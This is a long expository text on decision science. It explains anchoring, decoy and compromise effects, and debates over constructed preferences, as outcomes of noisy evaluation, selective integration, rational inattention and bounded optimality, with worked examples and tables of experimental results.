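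The theory offers an explanation for the endowment effect, in which people ask more to give up an object than others would pay to get it. Suppose a person knows five reasons why a mug is worth having and five why it isn't. She recalls four reasons from whichever set she considers first and only two from the other. If she starts at $5, adds $1 for each merit she recalls and subtracts $1 for each fault, she will value the mug at $7 when she considers its merits first and at $3 when she considers its faults first.

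Johnson and colleagues found that sellers did begin with the merits and buyers with the faults, as *Memory retrieval processes help explain the incumbency advantage* recounts. When the researchers reversed the order of the questions, the gap between the prices disappeared, which suggests that participants weren't only listing reasons to justify a price they already had in mind. Changing only the order of the questions also produced a similar gap among people who didn't own the object.

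Economists usually explain the endowment effect by loss aversion. Composto, Duncan and colleagues note in *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* that there is no clear evidence that loss aversion comes from different emotional reactions to losses and gains. If loss aversion comes partly from the order in which people search their memories, then the extra weight on losses in the accumulator model of context effects may not reflect taste alone.

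### Random numbers and orderly prices

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec reported that an irrelevant number could change how much people would pay for ordinary products. They showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each one for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each, knowing they might really have to buy one. The table gives the average maximum price for four of the products among the fifth of students with the lowest numbers and the fifth with the highest.

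| Product | Lowest numbers | Highest numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |

Students with high numbers offered about three times as much as those with low numbers, yet both groups offered more for the keyboard than for the trackball and more for the rare wine than for the average one. More than 95 per cent of the students ranked these pairs the same way. Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness, because the overall level of the prices is arbitrary but the prices are consistent with one another.

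The students might not have known how much they would enjoy the products, so the researchers also used an unpleasant noise, which participants heard before pricing it. They asked some participants whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Participants then named the payment they wanted for hearing noises of various lengths. The 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average, and the 50-cent group asked for 60. Both groups asked for more to hear longer noises. The gap between the groups didn't close over nine rounds, although participants heard the noise again whenever their price was accepted.

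Participants may also have taken the suggested price as information about what was reasonable. To test this, Ariely and colleagues gave 44 people three different noises, each with its own suggested price. One group saw 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and the other saw the same prices in reverse. By the third noise, both groups had the same information because they had seen the same three prices. But the group that started with 10 cents asked for 45 cents, and the group that started with 90 cents asked for 63. The first price had more influence than the most recent one, which suggests that people were trying to be consistent with their earlier answers.

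Later results are mixed. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found very weak effects on prices for common goods and none on prices for gambles. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the noise experiment and found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. But Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019) combined earlier data with new replications and concluded that irrelevant numbers generally influence what people will pay. The effect is probably real but smaller than in the original table, where each column averages the answers of only about 11 students.

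### Why orderly choices don't prove a stable value

Ariely and colleagues suggest that people begin with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a student considers any price from $5 to $30 reasonable for the average wine, and any price from $10 to $50 reasonable for the rare one. Her social security number ends in 25, and for whatever reason she says she would buy the average wine for $25. To be consistent with that answer, she must price the rare wine above $25. If she remembers all her earlier answers and respects transitivity, she will never contradict herself. But if her number had ended in 10, she might have given an equally consistent set of much lower prices.

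An observer who saw only one set of prices could easily conclude that they came from a stable underlying value. Economists often look for such values in how people respond to changes, for instance by checking that they buy less of something when its price rises. Gary Becker pointed out in 1962 that even random choices would pass this test. If shoppers have no preference between apples and pears and divide $10 between the two at random, they will spend $5 on apples on average. That buys five apples when the price is $1, but only two and a half when it is $2.

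Whether people consider an experience good or bad can even depend on which question they are asked first. In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, Ariely and colleagues asked some students whether they would pay to hear Ariely read poetry, and others whether they would listen if they were paid. The students asked about paying then offered more money for longer readings, while the others demanded more. The answers were consistent within each group but implied opposite opinions of the poetry.

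### Is there a preference underneath?

The economist Charles Plott proposed a rival view in 1996, the discovered-preference hypothesis. It holds that people have consistent preferences but need practice, feedback and incentives to find out what they are. Their choices are impulsive and erratic at first, but come to reflect what they really want as they gain experience. On this view, a preference reversal in a laboratory may show only that the participants were new to the task.

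Itamar Simonson, who had helped to establish several context effects, argued in 2008 that researchers had taken the idea of constructed preferences too far. He thinks people also have inherent preferences, dispositions to like or dislike things, including things they have never tried. In the example that gives his article its title, a shopper offered soft, medium and firm pillows may pick the medium one as a compromise, but how well she sleeps on it will depend on her and the pillow, not on the other pillows she was offered.

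The three views make similar predictions about familiar goods, and differ mainly on unfamiliar ones.

| View | Familiar goods | Unfamiliar goods |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed preference | Fairly stable, because people remember earlier answers or reuse the same method | Answers depend on the task, and early answers influence later ones |
| Discovered preference | Stable | Answers vary at first, then settle on the same value wherever they started |
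| Inherent preference | Stable if experience has shown people what they like | Choices depend on the context, but how much people like the good once they try it depends much less on it |

The noise experiments provide some evidence against Plott's hypothesis, because people who started from different numbers didn't settle on the same price. Ariely and colleagues also ran auctions in which students bid for the chance to be paid to listen to a noise. Bids within each group moved closer together over nine rounds, but the groups that had started from 10 cents remained far from those that had started from $1, with average bids of 67 cents and $2.11 for a one-minute noise. But nine rounds in 25 minutes may not be enough experience. In a field experiment by Alevy, Landry and List (2015), irrelevant numbers influenced some consumers in unfamiliar situations, but there was no evidence that the numbers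 influenced experienced consumers. That result is consistent with all three views.

Some of the same experiments support Simonson. Ariely and colleagues asked 90 students to rank a noise against other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. The students' social security numbers had affected the price they put on the noise, but had no detectable effect on where they ranked it. So their dislike of the noise seems to have been fairly stable, even though its price was not. A suggested number also changed how many seconds of noise people would endure to avoid a drink of vinegar and Gatorade, so the problem isn't limited to money. People may know which things they like better without knowing how much of one they would give up for another, which a utility function also has to specify.

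Simonson and Aner Sela reported further evidence in 2011 from a study of twins. Genes appeared to influence both how much people liked particular things, such as chocolate and jazz, and how often they chose compromise options, so people may inherit ways of choosing as well as tastes.

Bettman, Luce and Payne replied to Simonson that preferences can be both constructed and stable. A person who draws on the same memories and uses the same method each time will reach the same answer. It is also hard to tell whether someone's first taste of a food reveals an existing disposition or creates a new preference. Evidence that people's reactions can be predicted before they try something, as in the twin study, helps to distinguish the two, but only for the stable part of what they like.

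In 2016, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticised a different assumption, made by many behavioural economists, that an inconsistent person has a rational agent inside her whose consistent preferences can be recovered by correcting for her psychological errors. In their example, a cafeteria customer takes cake when the cake is at the front of the display and fruit when the fruit is. Even with unlimited attention, reasoning power and self-control, he may still want the cake more when it is at the front, and Infante and colleagues see no reason to think he could work out by logic alone which desire is correct. Cake and fruit are familiar to almost everyone, so on this view experience doesn't guarantee a preference that is independent of context.

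### A missing ranking or a missing goal

People who say that preferences are constructed may mean only that nobody has a stored ranking of all the options. That is compatible with having a fixed goal. A chess player has no stored ranking of every possible position, but she wants to win, and some moves serve that goal better than others. If having less time to think leads her to choose a different move in the same position, limited computation can explain the inconsistency.

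The work on effort and accuracy fits this description, because Payne and colleagues scored every choice against one set of weights. By that standard, an employer who hires Cara in a hurry has made a mistake, because Dan scores four points higher. But if the employer had no settled view about how much creativity matters until she saw the form, there may be no fact about whether Cara or Dan was the better choice.

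The psychologist David Krantz, whom Slovic quotes, takes this more radical position. He suggests that people have many goals with no common measure, and may have nothing to maximise. If so, faster or more careful calculation wouldn't necessarily make their choices consistent. *Human Preferences and Risky Choices* (Kusev, van Schaik and Juliusson, 2012) brings together psychologists on both sides. Chater, Johansson and Hall argue that people have no preferences about risk, and that past choices, or people's explanations of them, shape new ones. Hertwig and Gigerenzer argue that apparent inconsistencies can result from using the same strategies in different environments.

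The pricing experiments don't show whether there is a correct price that is too laborious for a student to work out, or no price until she gives one. A student who has just heard a noise knows how unpleasant it is, but to price it she would also have to think of what else she could do with the money and compare that with half a minute of discomfort. It is easier to tell which explanation is right when researchers set the goal themselves, as they did when they asked students to predict companies' market values.

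## How noisy evaluation of a single objective produces context effects

An agent that only wants to earn as much as possible can do best by letting an option it will never choose affect its decision. If the agent can't value its options precisely, that inferior option gives it evidence about how good the others are. Researchers have shown this with models that fix the agent's goal in advance, usually as maximizing expected value, so any inconsistency must come from how the agent pursues that goal.

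### What a beaten option reveals

For example, two boxes, A and B, each contain an amount between $0 and $1, with every amount equally likely. A player may keep one box. Each is worth 50 cents on average, so she has no reason to prefer either.

Now someone adds a third box, C, filled in the same way, and truthfully tells her that A contains more than C. The larger of two such amounts averages about 67 cents. She has learned nothing about B, which still averages 50 cents. She should therefore take A, which raises her average earnings from 50 cents to about 67.

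The player has no reason to take C, but adding it raises her chance of taking A from one half to certainty. This violates regularity, even though she only wants more money. C affects her choice because it shows her that A is better than at least one other option, and she has no such evidence about B.

### Two imperfect sources of evidence

Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Why contextual preference reversals maximize expected value*, built a model of choice between gambles on this idea. The agent has two sources of evidence, both unreliable. It multiplies each gamble's chance of winning, p, by its prize, v, but makes errors, so its result is

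C = p × v + ε,

where ε is a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The agent also compares the gambles in pairs on each attribute. It registers whether one chance or prize is larger than, smaller than or about equal to the other, and is sometimes wrong. It then chooses the gamble with the highest value of

E(p × v | all the calculations and all the comparisons),

which is the gamble's average true value in situations where the agent would have observed the same things.

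Howes and colleagues estimated these averages by simulation. The program draws a large number of choice sets from an assumed environment, which specifies how common different chances and prizes are. For each set, it generates the noisy calculations and comparisons that the agent would make, and records the gambles' true values with that pattern of observations. It then averages the values recorded for each pattern. When the agent faces a new choice, it looks up the pattern it has observed and takes the gamble with the highest average. An agent could also learn these averages from experience, as Chen, Chang and Howes's reinforcement-learning agent does.

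The agent that used both sources earned more than one that used the calculations alone. An agent that interprets its evidence correctly won't do worse on average with more of it, because it could always ignore the extra evidence. The comparisons are useful because they are subject to different errors from the calculations. For example, someone who struggles to multiply 0.83 by 12 can still see that 83 per cent is more than 78 per cent.

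Unlike the accumulator model of context effects, this model doesn't assume that losses count for more than gains. It also has no rule that favours dominating or intermediate options. Any such tendency must result from the table.

### Working out the effects from comparisons alone

In a simplified version of the model that is easy to work out by hand, the agent can't calculate at all but never makes a mistake in a comparison. Chances and prizes, with prizes measured as a fraction of the largest possible prize, are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The highest, middle and lowest of three such numbers average 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. With only two different numbers, the averages are 2/3 and 1/3.

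Wedell's safer gamble offers an 83 per cent chance of $12, and his riskier one offers a 67 per cent chance of $15. When the third gamble is a 78 per cent chance of $10, the safer gamble has the highest chance and the middle prize, so its expected value is 3/4 × 1/2, or 0.375. The riskier gamble has the lowest chance and the highest prize, so its expected value is 1/4 × 3/4, or about 0.19. The table gives the results for this and other third gambles. The choice depends only on the comparison within each row.

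| Third gamble | How it compares | Safer gamble | Riskier gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 78% chance of $10 | Worse than the safer gamble on both attributes | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 83% chance of $10 | Worse than the safer gamble on the prize only | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 78% chance of $12 | Worse than the safer gamble on the chance only | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 62% chance of $10 | Worse than both gambles on both attributes | 0.38 | 0.38 |
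| 51% chance of $18 | More extreme than the riskier gamble | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 88% chance of $13, unavailable | Better than the safer gamble on both attributes | 0.13 | 0.19 |

The first four of these added gambles illustrate the four decoy positions that Wedell tested. The full model of Howes and colleagues reproduces his results, including that the decoy dominated by both gambles failed to shift choices. As the table shows, beating the decoy is evidence that a gamble is good, but this evidence doesn't help the agent choose when both gambles beat it.

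Comparisons also account for Huber, Payne and Puto's finding that a more extreme decoy worked no better, because the order of the attributes stays the same however extreme the decoy is. They don't explain why it mattered which of the target's attributes the decoy fell short on. In the simplified version, the target's lead is the same in both cases (0.08), so people must use more than the order of the attributes.

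The compromise effect appears in the row for the 51 per cent chance of $18. Adding this gamble makes the riskier gamble the middle one on both attributes, so its value is 1/2 × 1/2, which is more than the 3/4 × 1/4 of each extreme. This depends on the agent multiplying the two scores. If the agent added them, the middle option would tie with the extremes.

Howes and colleagues derive the similarity effect from the same model. It can arise when the agent registers the safer gamble and its near-copy (an 82 per cent chance of $12.20) as about equal on both attributes. The comparisons then favour none of the three gambles, but the agent has two calculations of nearly the same value. If it pools them, it will choose the safer type about as often as the riskier gamble, and the safer gamble will split that share with its near-copy. If the agent instead notices the small differences, the near-copy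 counts as a compromise between the other two gambles and becomes more attractive. A neighbouring option can therefore produce either a similarity effect or a compromise effect, depending on how finely the agent compares.

In the simplified environment with three gambles, choosing at random earns 0.25 on average and a perfect calculator earns 0.445. An agent that uses only the comparisons earns 0.417, achieving about 85 per cent of the possible improvement over random choice.

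### As the arithmetic improves

When calculation noise goes to zero, the agent knows the value of each gamble, so the comparisons add no information and the context effects disappear. As a rough example, suppose the comparisons lead the agent to expect $12 from the safer gamble and $8 from the riskier one, with a typical error of $4 each, and its calculations happen to give the exact values, $9.96 and $10.05. If both kinds of error follow a bell curve, the agent should average the two estimates for each gamble, weighting each estimate in inverse proportion to its squared typical error.

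| Typical error of a calculation | Safer gamble | Riskier gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $10.98 | $9.03 | Safer |
| $1 | $10.08 | $9.93 | Safer |
| 10 cents | $9.96 | $10.05 | Riskier |

With a typical error of $1, the agent gives up 9 cents of expected value because of the decoy. It can't tell in advance that its calculation is right this time. Over many choices, it would lose more by trusting its calculations completely.

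The same reasoning fits the weaker decoy effects that Farmer and colleagues, from the same research group, found when one gamble was clearly better.

### Options that are easy to compare

Howes and colleagues' agent compares attributes, but Natenzon (2019), in *Random Choice and Learning*, reaches a similar conclusion without dividing options into attributes. He starts from the premise that similar things are easier to compare. For example, people can more easily see which of two triangles is larger when they have the same shape, even if the difference in area is no greater.

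In his model, the Bayesian probit, the agent treats the options as random draws from one population, with true values μ that follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It receives a noisy signal of the value of each option i,

Xᵢ = μᵢ + εᵢ,

where the errors have a variance of 1/t, so a higher t means more precise information. The errors for options i and j have a correlation of σᵢⱼ, which is higher when the options are more alike. In a choice between two options, the probability of choosing i is

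Φ( √(t/2) × (μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(1 − σᵢⱼ) ),

where Φ converts a score on the bell curve into a probability. When the correlation is high, the two errors are nearly the same and mostly cancel out in the comparison, so the agent makes fewer mistakes.

An ordinary probit model chooses the option with the highest signal, and therefore satisfies regularity. Natenzon's agent instead chooses the option with the highest expected value given all the signals. Suppose, as an extreme case, that it knows almost nothing about A, B and C except that A is better than C. Three of the six possible rankings remain (ABC, ACB and BAC, from best to worst). A comes first in two of them, so the agent should choose A. If it knew instead that C was better than A, it should choose C. In both cases it doesn't choose B, because it can't easily compare B with either of the others.

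*Preference reversal or limited sampling?* (Natenzon, 2016) applies the model to female túngara frogs, which choose males by their calls. In experiments by Amanda Lea and Michael Ryan, females heard recorded calls from different loudspeakers.

| Calls the female hears | Chooses A | Chooses B | Chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 37% | 63% | – |
| B and C | – | 69% | 31% |
| A and C | 84% | – | 16% |
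| A, B and C | 55% | 28% | 17% |
| A, B and C, with C out of reach | 61% | 39% | – |

Lea and Ryan concluded that the frogs were irrational, because the females preferred B to A until they also heard C. Natenzon argues that they may prefer B in both cases. Choices between pairs suggest that B is best and C worst, yet females picked C over B more often than they picked C over A. That makes sense if A and C are easier to compare. Natenzon estimates that the errors in judging A and C have a correlation of 0.95, while those for A and B have a correlation of only 0.15. The typical error in judging the difference is then about 1.1 for A and C and 4.7 for A and B, on a scale where the males' true values typically differ from the average by 1. A female can therefore hear fairly clearly that A is better than C, but can barely tell how A compares with B.

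The model fits the table closely, but it has seven adjustable parameters and the table contains only six independent proportions. Its prediction of unseen data is more impressive. Natenzon estimated the model without the last row, and it predicted that row's proportions as 61 and 39 per cent, exactly as observed. The best model that obeys regularity predicted 42 and 58. Still, one successful prediction from such a flexible model is limited evidence about how frogs choose. The analysis does show that preferring A in one set and B in another is compatible with a single ranking.

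### Ignoring part of the evidence

The agents described so far use everything they observe. In *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016) describe one that discards some of its evidence and earns more as a result. It looks at one attribute at a time and adds each option's score to that option's running total, but gives less weight to the lower score. They call this selective integration.

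The policy can make choices circular. Suppose three holidays have these scores, and the agent ignores the lower score completely.

| Attribute | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Cost (higher is cheaper) | 15 | 10 | 20 |
| Culture | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Total | 45 | 45 | 45 |

Between A and B, A is better on weather and cost and keeps 35 points, while B keeps only its 20 for culture. B likewise beats C, and C beats A, by the same 35 to 20. A milder discount makes the margins smaller, but the preferences are still circular.

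Tsetsos and colleagues tested this with a task in which the goal was clear. Twenty-eight people watched two streams of nine bars side by side, with each pair of bars shown for less than half a second, and then said which stream was taller on average. They could earn a bonus for accuracy. In some trials the two streams had equal averages, but one had the taller bar in six of the nine pairs. With three such streams, people chose A over B 61 per cent of the time, B over C 63 per cent and C over A 62 per cent. The experimenters described the bars as job candidates' scores, but conflicting motives seem unlikely to make someone misjudge the height of a bar.

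People also favoured streams whose bars varied more in height. Discarding the lower bar of each pair can explain this, but counting wins can't. If one stream has bars of 20 and 10 and the other has two of 15, each wins once, but discarding the lower bars leaves the first with 20 points and the second with 15. The preference for the frequent winner was about as strong when each pair stayed on the screen for longer, and stronger when the streams contained 12 pairs rather than six, so a lack of time alone didn't cause it.

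Mezzadri and Woodford provide further evidence that people judge such sequences pair by pair. They kept the numbers in two sequences the same and changed only which ones appeared together, and people were more accurate when the paired numbers were closer in value. Mezzadri and Woodford also find that for some people the comparison may be noisier when the difference is large, so selective integration isn't the only explanation for these judgements.

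### Why discarding evidence can pay

The benefit of selective integration depends on when the noise occurs. Early noise affects the scores before the agent compares them, whereas late noise affects the running totals. In one simulation, Tsetsos and colleagues gave the agent 12 pairs of scores from streams averaging 100 and 95, each with a standard deviation of 10. A normal approximation with these values gives the following accuracy.

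| | Adds up everything | Halves the lower score |
|---|---|---|
| No late noise | 89% | 86% |
| Late noise with a standard deviation of 15 at each step | 75% | 84% |

When an agent adds up every score in full, the better stream gains an average lead of 5 per pair, with a standard deviation of about 14. Halving the lower score in each pair increases the average lead to about 17, because the better stream usually has the higher score, but it also increases the standard deviation to about 56. Without late noise, halving reduces accuracy because the lead grows proportionally less than the variation. Late noise adds variation with a standard deviation of about 21 to the difference between the totals at each step, which is large relative to 14 but small relative to 56. It therefore lowers accuracy by only 2 points for the agent that halves the lower score, compared with 14 points for the agent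 that adds up everything.

If people use selective integration to protect themselves from late noise, those with more late noise should discard more information. Across the four experiments, the correlation between the estimates of late noise and of how much information people discarded ranged from 0.52 to 0.81. *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice* also reports a positive correlation, of more than 0.43. Both estimates come from fitting a model to the same choices, which can create a spurious correlation, but simulations in both studies suggest that the fitting method wasn't responsible.

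Tsetsos and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could do better still by amplifying both scores equally until the late noise no longer mattered. They rule this out because of the same biological limits that motivate normalisation. Selective integration is therefore best only among the policies they consider feasible. It also becomes less useful as early noise increases, because the higher score is then less likely to belong to the better option.

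The same policy can produce a decoy effect. Suppose Bali scores 35 for weather and 15 for cost, and Berlin scores 10 and 30. If the agent ignores the lower score on each attribute, Bali wins by 35 to 30. Suppose the agent then also considers Dresden, which scores 10 and 25, and ignores only the lowest of the three scores on each attribute. Dresden ranks last on weather (if the tie with Berlin is broken against it), so Berlin keeps its 10 points and wins by 40 to 35. This choice is a mistake, because Bali has the higher true total, 50 to 40, but the policy that leads to such mistakes still does better on average.

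Some psychologists doubt that the circular choices reflect circular preferences. A person whose ranking changed at random among A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B would choose A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time, even though each choice came from a transitive ranking. In the fourth experiment, 21 people chose repeatedly among the same three candidates, and 11 had significantly circular choices (one opposite to the predicted direction). Only three passed a stricter test that rules out changing rankings. One of them chose A over B 80 per cent of the time, B over C 81 per cent and C over A 82 per cent.

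Davis-Stober and colleagues argued that the pattern could be an artefact of combining different kinds of trial. Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016) reject this in *Reply to Davis-Stober et al*. *Recasting a biologically motivated computational model within a Fechnerian and random utility* (2017) connects selective integration with standard models of transitive preference. The dispute matters more for how to describe the choices than for whether they require conflicting goals, because everyone in the experiment had the same task of finding the higher average.

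### Distorting values to protect them from noise

Late noise can also make it worthwhile to distort the value of a single option. In Juechems, Balaguer and colleagues, in *Optimal utility and probability functions for agents with finite computational precision*, an agent chooses between two gambles by comparing

U = v(x) × w(p),

where x is the prize, p is its probability, and v and w are functions that may distort them. Random noise affects the comparison. Juechems and colleagues searched for the functions that would earn the most. Without noise, the best policy was to leave both numbers alone. With noise, it was to compress them, as a square root does, so that differences between small numbers count for more and differences between large ones for less.

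For example, two gambles might have expected values of 0.04 and 0.09, a difference of 0.05, on a scale where the best possible gamble is worth 1. If the agent takes the square root of every prize and probability, the values become 0.2 and 0.3, and the difference doubles. With an assumed noise level of 0.05 in their formula, the agent's chance of picking the better gamble rises from 73 to 88 per cent. The same transformation makes gambles worth 0.81 and 0.90 harder to tell apart, but such high-value gambles are rarer. When prizes and probabilities are drawn evenly between 0 and 1, about 60 per cent of gambles are worth less than 0.25.

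Prospect theory assumes a value curve that bends in this way, and this work offers a reason for the bend, at least for gains. The work doesn't explain why people divide outcomes into gains and losses, or why losses weigh more than gains. It also can't explain a decoy effect by itself, because the value of each gamble doesn't depend on the others.

People tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, which the noise alone also doesn't explain. Juechems and colleagues obtained this pattern only after they gave the agent a preference for predictable outcomes as well as high earnings. They also describe a well-known inconsistency. Many people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. The second pair divides both probabilities in the first by four, which can't change which gamble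 has the higher U if w is a simple power of p. The reversal depends on overweighting small probabilities and underweighting large ones, so in this account it also depends on the added preference for predictable outcomes.

Juechems and colleagues also used the concern for predictability to make a new prediction, which is stronger support than fitting known behaviour. In two experiments with 200 people, some received the prize or nothing, as in an ordinary gamble, and the rest received the gamble's expected value for certain. Simple compression should describe people better when the payment is certain, because predictability no longer matters. It did, and prospect theory's weighting described people better when the payment was risky. People who compressed prizes more also tended to compress probabilities more when the payment was certain, as the theory predicts if both distortions serve to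 increase earnings.

### How much depends on the assumptions

All these models assume that some noise remains however hard the agent tries. Noise alone isn't enough to produce systematic context effects. In the simulations in *Choice mechanisms for past, temporally extended outcomes*, for example, sensory noise helped the worse option as often as the better one. The systematic effects come from how the agent takes its noise into account, so an agent that responds optimally must have at least an implicit estimate of how noisy it is.

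*Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference* argues that people fail to account for the noise in their own reasoning. If so, they would trust their calculations too much and rely too little on easy comparisons, so decoys should affect them less than they would affect an ideal agent with the same noise. The correlations between late noise and selective integration suggest instead that people adapt to their own limits, though they could do so without being aware of those limits.

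The agent's assumptions about its environment matter just as much. In the toy case, beating C is evidence that A contains more money because C is a random draw. Suppose instead that a shopkeeper who wants to sell A makes C by copying A and removing 10 cents. A would then beat C however little A contained, so the player should still expect about half a dollar from each of A and B. If she has learned from random boxes, she will take A anyway. Decoys that marketers design to sell a product, or that experimenters place next to a target, are closer to the shopkeeper's box. At best, people respond to these decoys with a policy that works well in other environments.

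Unavailable options, or phantom decoys, are a harder test of this explanation. A phantom that is better than the target should make the target less popular, because the comparisons count against the target, as the last row of the table of gambles shows. Soltani, De Martino and Camerer found this with gambles, one of which they withdrew just before the choice. But in earlier experiments by Pratkanis and Farquhar, and by Pettibone and Wedell, a superior phantom made the target more popular. People may have wanted the phantom and settled for the nearest substitute, a motive that the reasoning about evidence doesn't include. The frog results don't help resolve this conflict, because the unavailable call was worse than the target.

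### Can such a model explain anything?

Critics object that for any behaviour, however odd, theorists can find limits that make it optimal. A shopper who always takes the leftmost product behaves optimally if looking to the right takes her enough effort. If theorists may choose the noise, the environment and the goal after seeing the data, we learn very little from calling a choice optimal.

A theorist who assumes particular limits on computation isn't then free to choose the behaviour as well. Once Howes and colleagues have fixed the noise and the environment, the table of conditional values follows, and they must use the same table for every kind of decoy. Their theory couldn't explain a strong effect from a decoy that both gambles dominate equally, or reversals that persisted when people could calculate values perfectly. A model with a free weight for each effect could fit either result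 by changing a weight.

Natenzon's Bayesian probit model also implies that if people choose A over B and B over C more than half the time, they must choose A over C more often than the smaller of those two proportions. If the proportions are 60 and 70 per cent, they must choose A over C more than 60 per cent of the time. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) proves that this condition is the only testable implication of a wider class of models for choices between pairs. The circular choices that Tsetsos and colleagues observed violate the condition, so the Bayesian probit can't describe those participants. Data can therefore contradict a model of optimal choice under noise.

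This reply doesn't show that people are optimal. Someone who takes any option that clearly beats another would show the attraction effect without estimating conditional values or knowing anything about the noise in her own calculations. *Noise and Bias*, a talk from March 2026, proposes that people mix imprecise estimates of value with simpler shortcuts, and reports support from two experiments on other biases. A stronger test of the optimal account would measure how accurately each person calculates in a separate task without decoys, then use that measurement to predict how much a decoy will affect her choices.

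## How limits on attention, memory and computing time produce inconsistency

Limits other than noisy calculation can also make an agent with a single goal inconsistent. Information may take too much effort to gather, some options may be hard to compare, memory may hold too little, and the best combination of choices may take too long to find. Economists have derived inconsistent choices from each of these limits. Some results show only that a limited agent may be inconsistent, while others show that it must be, or that it serves its goal better by breaking the rules of consistent choice.

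### The best program a machine can run

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a standard for judging limited agents. Perfect rationality requires the best action in every situation. Bounded optimality requires only that the agent's program does at least as well overall as any other program its hardware could run. For a machine M in an environment E with an objective U, the bounded-optimal program is the one with the highest value of

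V(program, M, E, U),

where V is the program's average score on the objective, and the comparison covers only programs that M can run. A chess program is bounded optimal if no other program on the same computer would win more games in the time allowed. It will still play some moves that a longer search would have rejected.

Nothing in this definition requires the program's choices to be coherent. Whether they are depends on the machine and on the problems it faces.

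### Paying for information

An agent can often choose how much to find out before it decides. In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, Matějka and McKay (2015) study an agent that may ask any questions about the options, but asking lowers its payoff in proportion to how much the answers reduce its uncertainty, measured by entropy. If the possible situations have probabilities p₁, p₂, …, entropy is −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …). It is zero when the agent is certain and highest when every situation is equally likely. The loss in payoff is roughly proportional to the number of yes-or-no questions the agent would need to ask.

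If the agent gathers the information that is worth its price and ignores the rest, its probability of choosing option i is

Pᵢ = wᵢ × exp(vᵢ/λ) / (the sum of wⱼ × exp(vⱼ/λ) over all options j),

where vᵢ is the option's true payoff and λ is the price of information. The weight wᵢ is the option's overall chance of being the agent's choice, before it learns anything. Without the weights, this is the formula for Steverson and colleagues' imprecise chooser. If all the options look alike beforehand, the weights are equal and regularity holds. Regularity can fail only when the agent already has different expectations about them.

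Matějka and McKay give an example with three actions, which we can adapt to a farmer choosing a crop. She knows that three years in four are dry.

| Crop | Payoff in a dry year | Payoff in a wet year |
|---|---|---|
| Rice | 0 | 1 |
| Barley | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sorghum | 2 | −2 |

Suppose λ is 0.5 and she can grow only rice or barley. Barley earns 0.5 every year. With a perfect forecast, she could switch to rice in wet years and earn 0.625 on average, but the forecast would cost 0.28, which is more than the 0.125 it adds. Less reliable forecasts cost less but aren't worth buying either, so she never plants rice.

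Now she can also grow sorghum. It would earn 1 on average if she planted it every year, but with a perfect forecast she could avoid it in wet years and earn 1.75. She therefore buys a forecast that is nearly perfect. When she expects a wet year, rice is her best crop, so she plants it in 99 per cent of wet years and fewer than 1 per cent of dry ones. Adding sorghum raises the share of years in which she plants rice from zero to about 25 per cent.

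The farmer's objective never changed, and she would earn less if she kept to her old rule of never planting rice. But the result holds only for some payoffs and beliefs, so an inattentive agent can violate regularity but does not have to.

It also doesn't explain the attraction effect. The farmer plants sorghum in most years, whereas people almost never choose a decoy. Matějka and McKay's agent never chooses an option it knows is worse than another in every situation, and such an option gives it no reason to learn more. If a buyer already knows that the third laptop is inferior, adding it should not change her choice unless it changes what she believes about the other two.

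This agent handles duplicate options more sensibly than Luce's rule does. If it knows that a red bus and a blue bus are equally fast, it treats them as one option, so adding the second bus doesn't reduce the train's share of choices.

### Options that are hard to compare

Matějka and McKay's agent pays the same price for any two answers that reduce its uncertainty equally. In practice, some comparisons are harder than others. Cassidy Shubatt and Jeffrey Yang's *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024, revised 2025) starts from the idea that comparisons are hard when they involve large trade-offs. Their measure of how easily someone can compare A with B depends on the ratio

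(the difference in value between A and B) / (A's advantages over B + B's advantages over A).

The ratio is 1 when one option dominates the other, and close to 0 when large advantages on each side nearly cancel out.

We can apply this to Wedell's gambles by lining up each gamble's outcomes from luckiest to unluckiest and counting every dollar equally. In the luckiest 67 per cent of cases, the riskier gamble pays $15 and the safer one $12, which gives the riskier gamble an advantage worth $2.01 when averaged over all cases. In the next 16 per cent, the safer gamble pays $12 and the riskier one nothing, which gives the safer gamble an advantage worth $1.92. The table compares this pair with the pairs that include the decoy, a 78 per cent chance of $10.

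| Pair | Difference in value | Total advantages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer and riskier | $0.09 | $3.93 | 0.02 |
| Safer and decoy | $2.16 | $2.16 | 1.00 |
| Riskier and decoy | $2.25 | $4.45 | 0.51 |

The safer gamble benefits because it is easier to compare with the decoy than the riskier gamble is, as in Natenzon's model. A decoy that both gambles dominate has a ratio of 1 with each, so it favours neither, as Wedell found. Natenzon has to estimate from people's choices how comparable two options are, whereas this ratio can be calculated from the options themselves.

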